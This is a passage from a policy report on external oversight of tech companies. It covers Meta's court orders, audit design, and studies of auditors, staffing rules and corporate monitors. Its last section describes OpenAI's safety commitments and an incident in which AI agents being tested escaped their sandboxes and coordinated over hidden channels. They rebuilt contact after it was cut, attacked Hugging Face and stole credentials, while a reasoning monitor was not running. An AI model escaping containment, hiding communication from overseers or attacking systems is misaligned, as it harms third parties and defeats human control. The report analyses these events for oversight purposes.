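Other duties are just as specific, but only Meta has the records needed to check them. A human must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. Meta must never recommend a teenager's account to an adult who has no connection to it. This second rule may be the most important in the order, because Biedscheid considered recommendations that connect adults with teenagers the most significant source of sexual exploitation on the platforms. A search of Meta's recommendation logs could show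 fairly quickly whether the company was obeying the rule, but the order doesn't give the state the right to run one.

The weakest of the measurable duties concerns images of child sexual abuse. The state had wanted Meta to detect 99 percent of those that users post. Biedscheid instead told Meta to report its current rate of detecting new images and improve on it by at least 5 percent over the five years. To calculate a detection rate, Meta needs an estimate of how many images it missed, and the order gives no method for making one. It is also unclear in the order whether 5 percent means percentage points. If Meta starts at 60 percent, the target could be 63 or 65 percent. Meta also reports the starting figure itself, and a low one would make the target easier to reach.

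Biedscheid had already found Meta's existing public reports on harmful content inadequate, citing an expert who testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems were. The new detection figure could mislead in much the same way.

The police can check fairly well whether Meta is meeting one of its duties, which is to have a person look at each report of new abuse images involving New Mexico users before sending it to the national clearing house for such reports. When nobody at the company has looked, the police need a warrant to open the file. A police commander testified that this happened with about 75 percent of Meta's reports for New Mexico. That share should fall if Meta obeys the order, and the police will notice if the share doesn't fall.

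A court that insists on measurable duties can also end up favoring whatever is easy to count. Biedscheid rejected the state's proposals for changing Meta's recommendation algorithms as "vague and aspirational", although he agreed that algorithmic recommendations contributed to addictive use. At least as important, he thought the proposals would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also declined to restrict autoplay and endless scrolling, partly because doing so only at Meta could have damaged the company while its competitors kept using them.

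The judge could have taken a middle course between accepting the state's proposal and refusing it. He could have asked a monitor to propose a way of measuring, say, the detection rate, heard Meta's objections and then set the standard himself. The monitor would have supplied technical knowledge that a court lacks.

### The chatbot duties

The order also covers Meta's AI chatbots. Levine had testified about how adults and teenagers could misuse them for sexualised conversations. Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected misuse, since it had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools.

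He gave the company two duties, both limited to users in New Mexico:

- it must prohibit and prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots;
- it must prohibit and prevent adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a romantic or sexualised interaction with anyone under 18.

These duties state the required result clearly but include no test for it. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a few conversations without a failure prove very little. Someone would need to decide how many conversations to try, how hard to push the chatbot and what to do about a single failure. Read literally, "prevent" allows no failures, which probably no developer can guarantee. The state and Meta may argue about what failure rate is tolerable, and the order doesn't set one.

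The first duty also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called the age checks he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient", because federal children's privacy law limited what he could require. He also exempted WhatsApp from his orders, so it is unclear whether the duties apply to a Meta chatbot used there.

A monitor could have been particularly useful for the chatbots. Testers posing as teenagers could run the same large set of conversations every few months and publish the failure rate. The state can still hire outside testers to do this, but they would not see Meta's own test results or know when it changed the underlying model.

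### The settlement three weeks later

On 26 August, Meta settled with most of the other states. The trial brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey was in its second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the coalition at 51 attorneys general. The federal judge in Oakland entered the consent judgment the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*.

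That judge had a much easier question than Biedscheid. When both sides agree on a judgment, the court asks whether it is "fair, reasonable and equitable", lawful and within the general scope of the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Biedscheid had to decide whether a monitor was justified over Meta's objections. The approval in Oakland therefore doesn't mean that a second judge examined the same evidence and found an overseer necessary.

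The settlement also set specific terms for the auditor to check. Teenagers face a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and cannot use either between midnight and 6 am, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The daily limit is stricter than New Mexico's 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta must also hide like counts by default and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. The judgment includes numerical accuracy terms for age checks.

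A negotiated deal can include trades that a judge can't impose. ComplexDiscovery reports that the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to build a model that spots users under 13. Biedscheid had complained that federal privacy law was hindering that kind of model.

| | The monitor New Mexico wanted | What New Mexico's judge ordered | The auditor in the multistate settlement |
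|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The court | No monitor; the state picks its own reviewers | Meta and the states together |
| Who pays | Meta | Meta pays for its own reports | Meta |
| Standard | Largely undefined | The duties in the order | The duties in the consent judgment |
| Access | Internal systems and confidential reports from staff | Meta's reports | Raw data, systems, records and staff, except privileged material |
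| Who reads the findings | The public, among others | The court, the state and the public | A committee of attorneys general; the public gets summaries |
| Term | At least five years | Five years | Five reports, while most duties last ten years |

### How the audit works

Section III of the consent judgment requires Meta and the states to agree on the auditor. This is a compromise between letting the company nominate its overseer, as happened with Volkswagen, and imposing one, as happened with Apple. Joint selection should keep out firms obviously friendly to Meta, but it may also keep out the toughest candidates, because Meta can reject them.

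The auditor answers to a committee of up to six attorneys general from both parties. Swift (2026) writes that the auditor and the committee together will decide whether Meta is honouring the settlement. A bipartisan committee may be harder for Meta to win over than a single official, and its work is less likely to stop when one state elects a new attorney general. But its members have other duties and will depend heavily on their staff to understand a technical audit.

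The auditor then works from a written plan that sets out how to test whether Meta is meeting its duties under the judgment. To test the two-hour limit, for example, the auditor could read Meta's description of the feature, try it on a few accounts or analyse usage records for a large sample of teenagers. Only the usage records would show how often the limit fails.

Section III makes that kind of test possible by giving the auditor access to raw data as well as to Meta's staff. The auditor can check managers' statements against usage records, whereas PwC largely relied on such statements at Facebook. The section also protects employees who talk to the auditor, which may help with problems that leave little trace in the data, such as a decision to postpone an inconvenient fix.

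Meta sees the auditor's draft reports before the committee does. This is useful because the company can correct factual mistakes, but it also lets Meta press for softer findings, as Standard Chartered did with Deloitte. The committee could guard against that by asking the auditor for every draft and Meta's comments on it.

When the auditor finds a failing, Meta has 30 days to produce a corrective action plan, and the plan needs approval within 90. Wells Fargo took years to produce an acceptable plan, even under a growth limit. Instead of a growth limit, the Meta judgment relies on the courts, which have serious power to enforce or modify its terms, but the states would have to go back to court to use it.

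The public gets summaries of the findings, which can leave out the details an outside researcher would need to question a conclusion. Meta pays the auditor's fees, as companies nearly always do. The committee's role makes this less worrying than it was in the foreclosure review, but the auditor may still hope for other work from Meta or similar companies.

### Where Meta could limit the audit

Meta can withhold or redact legally privileged material, as any company can. Apple and Volkswagen both used privilege to keep information from their monitors. Safety decisions at a company facing lawsuits often pass through its lawyers, so a document about a risk to teenagers could easily be privileged in part. The audit will be more credible if the auditor reports how much Meta held back and on which subjects.

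Meta could also use confidentiality to withhold embarrassing results. It has a fair claim to protect users' data and the details of its systems for catching predators, since publishing those details would help people evade detection. But failure rates rarely reveal anything useful to a predator, so the summaries could include them without much danger.

Changes to the work plan may be the least visible of the openings. Meta's products will change during the settlement, and the auditor will have to adapt the plan. But if a difficult test disappears, the next report may look better than the last one even though the product hasn't improved. Readers could spot this if each summary listed the tests added or dropped since the previous one.

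The attorneys general have also described the audit as broader than it is under Section III. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that the auditor and the states would regularly assess both the "implementation and the efficacy" of the new features, but Section III mainly concerns whether Meta is complying. If Meta applied the two-hour limit perfectly and teenagers moved to another app for the rest of the evening, Meta would still pass a compliance audit, though parents might reasonably think the limit had failed.

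The auditor's term covers only five reports, although most of Meta's duties last ten years. At one report a year, the audits would stop about halfway through. The states could still sue over a violation, but they would have lost their best way of finding one. Root Martinez's warning that a monitor's effect often fades after the monitorship ends applies here too. In the later years, Meta would have the most reason to test how closely anyone was still watching.

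Whistleblowers who used to work at Meta consider the auditor a key part of the deal, according to Swift, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect. In May, Meta's witnesses warned that a monitor would slow down safety work, but in August the company accepted an auditor with access to its data and staff. It was in the middle of a trial and may have preferred the auditor to the risk of losing. Still, it evidently decided it could accept an outsider whose job was to check a written list.

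### Whether anyone has the job yet

Meta and the states had 60 days to select the auditor. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* gives 26 September as the first payment deadline, 30 days after the settlement took effect, so the selection period would have ended around 26 October unless the two sides extended it. No appointment appears to have been publicly announced by early December.

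In early November, just over two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for children online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. New Mexico may get its first evidence sooner, because Meta's first progress report there is due on 31 December 2026, unless an appeal has paused the order.

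## Measured effects of independent auditors, staffing minimums and bank orders

Even if Meta's auditor reports favourably, outsiders won't know whether a more independent auditor would have agreed. Any single case has this problem, because nobody can see what the company would have done under a different order or none. Researchers can learn more by comparing organisations under a rule with similar ones not subject to it. They have done this for factory auditors, hospital nurse staffing, bank orders and corporate monitors, but only the auditor research used random assignment.

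### An experiment with factory auditors in India

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

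In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years while the rest kept the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
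|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance for the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

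A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or about $800, so auditors who charged 24,000 under the old rules were probably not taking all the readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

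The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones. This largely rules out the idea that the new rules attracted better auditors. It also suggests that the consulting firms that softened their reports for banks in New York might have behaved differently if the banks had not been their clients.

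About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

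The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them probably stayed above the limit. These plants also risked the most severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was below 10 percent. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed plants' conduct mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

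### Why the parts of the experiment can't be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depended on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, auditors known for leniency will still get work. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring pollution may still invent the readings. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work.

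The bonuses for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so their effect can be partly separated. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations there when the bonuses began, and it did not jump at the other plants. The bonuses probably made the reports more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at plants under the old rules also became more accurate when a college had recently rechecked their work, which is tentative evidence that the rechecks helped.

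No similar test isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show that a regulator could fix a bad audit system just by paying auditors directly. Senator Reed's proposal that agencies hire consultants directly covered only part of the package tested in Gujarat.

The package was fairly cheap, at an estimated $1,300 or so per plant. The researchers estimated, much more tentatively, that the reduction in pollution was worth $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warned that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The new rules also didn't increase participation. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it.

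The results should carry over best to duties that a second person can check by repeating a measurement. In Gujarat, a college could repeat a reading about ten days later with the same methods. A second auditor could recheck Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers in much the same way, or repeat a set of test conversations with a chatbot. A finding that a bank's risk staff have enough "stature" would be much harder to recheck.

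Random assignment is also less practical where a few large companies each have complicated systems, because a new auditor may need months to understand them. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Longer terms would probably keep much of the benefit, as long as the company could not dismiss the auditor or choose the next one.

### Minimum numbers of nurses

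The best evidence on staffing mandates comes from hospitals. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse numbers at selected hospitals, including one nurse for every four patients on day shifts. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients. It used the records of about 489,000 patients from before the change and two years after it, and a survey of 17,010 nurses.

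The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11 percent at the hospitals with the new minimums and rose by 7 percent at the other hospitals, though that rise could be chance. Readmissions within a week stayed flat where the minimums applied and rose by 6 percent elsewhere. Stays became shorter in both groups, but more so at the hospitals with minimums.

Outcomes also improved more at hospitals where staffing improved more. For each reduction of one patient per nurse, the odds of death and of readmission each fell by about 7 percent. This makes it more likely that the extra nurses, rather than some other change at the same hospitals, were responsible.

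QUT (2021), a Queensland university involved in the research, put the benefits at 145 fewer deaths, 255 fewer readmissions and 29,222 fewer days in hospital. The savings were about A$70 million. According to India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*, the policy required 167 extra staff, which cost about A$33 million over two years.

Queensland did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. The state's health department also helped pay for the study of its own policy. The sample included only adults on general medical and surgical wards and excluded women giving birth and psychiatric patients, according to slides published by Queensland Health. Still, the study is fairly strong evidence that a staffing minimum can save lives, because it was large and found a link between staffing and outcomes.

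### Weaker evidence from California, Korea and nursing homes

In 2004, California became the first American state to introduce minimum nurse staffing levels. It now requires one nurse for every five patients on general wards and one for every two in critical care, according to *Citation Network Analysis of Nurse Staffing Research from the Past Two Decades*. The same article cites reviews that found robust links between higher staffing and fewer hospital deaths. But *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*, a study that followed American hospitals over time, describes earlier research on the subject as inconclusive.

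Links between staffing and deaths are weaker evidence for a staffing law than the Queensland comparison. A well-funded hospital may have both more nurses and better equipment, so forcing a poorer hospital to hire nurses might help less than the link suggests. Looking only at California could also overstate the effect of its law, because staffing was rising nationally. Registered nursing hours per patient on general wards in American hospitals rose by 22.9 percent between 2004 and 2011.

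Staffing minimums also need enforcement, even when compliance is fairly easy to check. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63 percent of the country's larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

A 2024 federal rule could have provided a very large test of staffing minimums in American nursing homes. It set minimum hours of nursing care per resident and required a registered nurse on site at all times. Nursing homes objected that they could not find or afford the staff. A federal judge in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025, Congress then blocked enforcement until 2034, and the government repealed them in December 2025. The minimums never took effect, so there are no results to measure.

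Minimum nurse staffing levels probably work better than a minimum number of compliance officers would. A nurse with fewer patients can watch each one more closely and act when something goes wrong, usually without persuading an executive first. Compliance officers often need someone else to act on what they find, as they did at HSBC. Queensland's policymakers also knew what the work was and roughly how much of it one nurse could do. An authority setting a minimum for another industry would first have to work out both.

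### What orders do to banks

American regulators have issued enough orders against banks for economists to study them statistically. *Enforcement actions and bank behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2013) examined sanctions from 2000 to 2010. It found that banks held a smaller share of risky assets after regulators acted over their basic financial soundness. But their returns also became more volatile and their risk of insolvency rose, possibly because the regulators had acted too late.

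The later journal version, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, reports more favourable results. On average, banks' shares of risky assets and bad loans fell after an order, although banks did not build up more capital. The improvements were smaller after the financial crisis, when banks had less room to make changes. These results don't prove that managers became more careful, because a bank can improve both measures by selling or writing off bad loans.

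A fair comparison group is also hard to find because regulators choose which banks to act against. Banks with many risky assets are more likely to receive an order, and some of them would have reduced their risks without one. Political influence may also affect which banks regulators choose. Thomas Lambert found that banks that lobbied were less likely to face enforcement, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute.

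Banks without a formal order may also have been under pressure from supervisors. Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2018), in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management*, note that informal actions are much more numerous than the formal ones earlier researchers studied. A bank that had received private warnings, as Wells Fargo did for years, could therefore look like one under no pressure in a comparison based only on formal orders.

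Orders can also do harm. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019) found in *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits* that a bank's deposits fell by 8.5 percent in the year after an order, and its uninsured deposits fell by 14.5 percent. The prospect of losing depositors may encourage other banks to behave, but the loss also weakens a bank that is already in trouble.

The damage can spread to the bank's customers. *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) studied severe orders against banks that operated in a single local market. In the affected counties, income grew more slowly, the number of businesses fell and unemployment rose for a time. It linked these effects to reduced lending.

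All these studies measure a bank's finances or the local economy. They don't test whether a bank treated its customers better after an order, or whether the staff it had to hire made any difference, so they are little help in judging the compliance orders at Wells Fargo.

### Companies with and without monitors

Congress's auditors at the GAO examined 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with companies between 1993 and September 2009. They found that the department had no way to assess how much the agreements helped it fight corporate crime (*Corporate Crime*, 2009).

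GAO recommended that the department develop measures, and suggested using a company's completion of the terms as a stand-in for reform. In December 2010 the department produced its first annual report, which counted the agreements that had ended successfully and unsuccessfully that year. GAO then marked its recommendation as carried out. HSBC would count as a success by this measure, even though its monitor stayed on for bank regulators.

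The advocacy group Public Citizen argues in *Soft on Corporate Crime* that these agreements "do not work" and points to large companies that have avoided prosecution more than once. These cases are a good reason to doubt the department's optimism, but they can't show that prosecution would have worked better. A multinational with hundreds of thousands of employees will probably commit more violations than a small company whatever prosecutors do.

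A fairer test compares companies that settled on similar terms with and without a monitor. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, made this comparison for 193 agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019, of which 59 required a monitor. They counted later penalties for violations of any kind, not just the kind that led to the agreement. More than 60 percent of the violations concerned employment or the environment.

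Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than companies without one. The difference largely disappeared after the monitor left, which supports Root Martinez's warning.

Gallo and colleagues translate the percentages into eight to twelve fewer violations per company, which seems too high. They apply the reduction to all 46 violations that the average company had over about 20 years, but the average agreement lasted only 30 months. A monitor more plausibly prevented one or two violations.

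Prosecutors required a monitor more often when the offence was serious, and less often when the company had reported itself or had a more independent board, so assignment was not random. The researchers therefore matched companies on such features and on the wording of their agreements, and the result held. Before the agreements, violations had followed similar trends in companies with and without monitors. The researchers also checked whether regulators scrutinised a company less while it had a monitor, and found no drop in environmental inspections. However, the data cover only violations that an agency caught and penalised.

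Some of the improvement may have come from other terms in the agreements. In one version of the analysis, companies that had to change their boards committed about 19 percent fewer violations during the agreement, whether or not they had a monitor. There is weaker evidence that much of this improvement lasted after the agreement ended.

The researchers also looked for changes in company culture by studying executives' unscripted remarks on investor calls. Executives talked more about ethics and compliance while the monitor was present, but this later fell back. The increase lasted longer when the monitorship was long or the monitor had done the job before. This is a rather weak measure, because an executive can learn to talk about ethics without changing how the company operates.

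Monitors cost companies about 2 percent of their net income on average. Companies that had one also innovated less afterwards, as measured by their patents, and this decline lasted longer than the fall in violations. Monitors may have made managers more cautious, or the companies may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. The possible loss of innovation matters in any industry that depends on new technology, but an authority may want some caution from a company that has been taking dangerous risks.

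*Crime and Punishment*, a more recent study of corporate prosecutions, acknowledges that there is still little evidence on how these settlements affect companies' later behaviour. Gallo and colleagues have partly filled the gap, but they could not test whether particular powers, such as access to raw data, make a monitor more effective. That is hard to study because most monitors' reports are secret. The Justice Department has retreated from monitors since 2025, so some companies that would once have had a monitor now settle without one. Researchers could compare their later violations with those of similar companies that settled earlier.

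## OpenAI's conditions with state attorneys general and California's lawsuit

Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Meta came under orders after authorities accused them of breaking the law. OpenAI instead accepted safety conditions in October 2025 so that two state attorneys general would not object to its reorganisation. Nine months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI.

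### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to move the business into a new for-profit company and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had objected to the plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more control over the business than any minority shareholder.

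OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California had authority because OpenAI operates there. Under California law, the attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

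Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office had investigated for a year and a half and "secured concessions" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under pressure from both, OpenAI gave up the idea of separating its nonprofit from its for-profit company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group.

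Bonta and Jennings had the most bargaining power before the restructuring went through, because they could withhold their agreement only once. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, could keep Wells Fargo under a growth limit until the bank satisfied the regulator.

### What OpenAI promised

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions, but only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

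The main safety conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Bonta receives a copy of the contract, and the Foundation must tell him in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

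When OpenAI Group's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. Not For Private Gain called this the most important concession, but expressed regret that it didn't explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The two boards share almost all their members, which weakens the Foundation's control. The memorandum separates them slightly. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer. The Foundation had a year to ensure that one more of its directors served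 only on its own board. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, delivered partly by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

OpenAI Group's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of the following:

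- a change in who controls OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a material weakening of the Foundation's special voting rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the clause that allows this covers only reviews of these corporate changes, not of how OpenAI tests its models.

### How it differs from a consent order

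The memorandum resembles a consent order in that OpenAI agreed to it without admitting wrongdoing and an authority can enforce it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, whereas the FTC's privacy orders expire after 20 years.

No judge entered the memorandum as a court judgment, so if OpenAI broke it, Bonta would first have to go to court and prove the breach rather than simply ask a judge to hold the company in contempt. The memorandum also sets no penalty, unlike ZTE's settlement, which put $400 million at risk.

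There is no outside monitor either. The Safety and Security Committee does part of a monitor's job and, unlike most monitors, can give orders. But its members are part-time directors of the organisation they oversee, and the memorandum gives them no inspectors. Kolter is entitled to the information that OpenAI Group's board receives, but this won't help him find out about a problem if managers don't tell the board.

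The memorandum doesn't require any number of safety staff, set their qualifications or fix a budget. Its closest provision requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This gives the Foundation a strong right to demand staff for the committee but doesn't oblige it to use that right. The website *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, therefore overstates the clause when it says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. Most of the Foundation directors who would make the demand also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would have to pay.

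The memorandum doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents to the state. Twitter's 2022 order, by contrast, set a deadline for reporting data breaches to the FTC.

### How OpenAI has kept the conditions

In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of OpenAI's compliance with each condition. The campaign is not neutral, since it regards the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", but it rated OpenAI compliant on several points and acknowledged how much it had to presume.

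| Condition | Rating in the review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in OpenAI Group's charter, but safety incidents raise doubts about whether directors follow it |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
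| OpenAI Group supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | The Foundation appointed one on 9 September, after the review |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several have business ties to OpenAI |
| Yearly public report | To be determined | None published at the time of the review |
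| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee has therefore used its power to delay releases, and the company complied. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why, so it is hard to tell whether it caught serious dangers or asked for routine extra checks.

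There is less reason to be confident about the committee's staffing. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no sign of anyone employed to help the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark doesn't prove that he overlooks the Foundation's oversight role, but it is an odd description of an organisation whose committee can stop a release.

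Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, is the new director who serves only on the Foundation's board. His appointment met the condition about six weeks before the deadline. After it, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors served on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

OpenAI's safety standards had also become confusing. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention the committee's power under the memorandum to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. California can penalise the company for violating the second document, but it mostly covers models in use outside OpenAI, while the older framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The more easily enforceable standard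 therefore covers less internal work, which is where OpenAI's most serious known failure occurred.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training and testing models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another. The models ran as agents, meaning that they carried out long tasks by themselves. Some found a way out. Not For Private Gain reconstructed what followed, largely from OpenAI's own reports and news coverage:

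- From 12 May, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed them that month but did not grasp what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.
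- The agents then found another way to communicate, got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but acknowledged that this software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

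The committee's best-known power, halting releases, could not have prevented this because the agents did the damage before any release. Its wider authority covered model development, so it could have asked whether the sandboxes were secure and whether anyone was watching the agents. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it asked, or whether managers told it about the earlier escapes. Either they told it and it let the tests continue despite a known risk, or they didn't and it needed a better source of information than the company's managers. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation, which is sensible but leaves the committee partly reviewing its own performance.

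The incident also raises the question of whether directors put the mission first. Resuming the tests after three days looks hasty in hindsight, and Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. But a bad decision doesn't prove a financial motive, since staff may have misjudged what the agents could do. To show a breach, an attorney general would probably need records of what the directors knew and why they acted.

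Afterwards, in August, OpenAI announced new safeguards, slowed some training and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. In 2026, it let in outside researchers, who found gaps in how it monitored its own agents, and it then extended that monitoring.

### California's allegations

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The allegations are unproven, and the state makes them "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff doesn't know directly.

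The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

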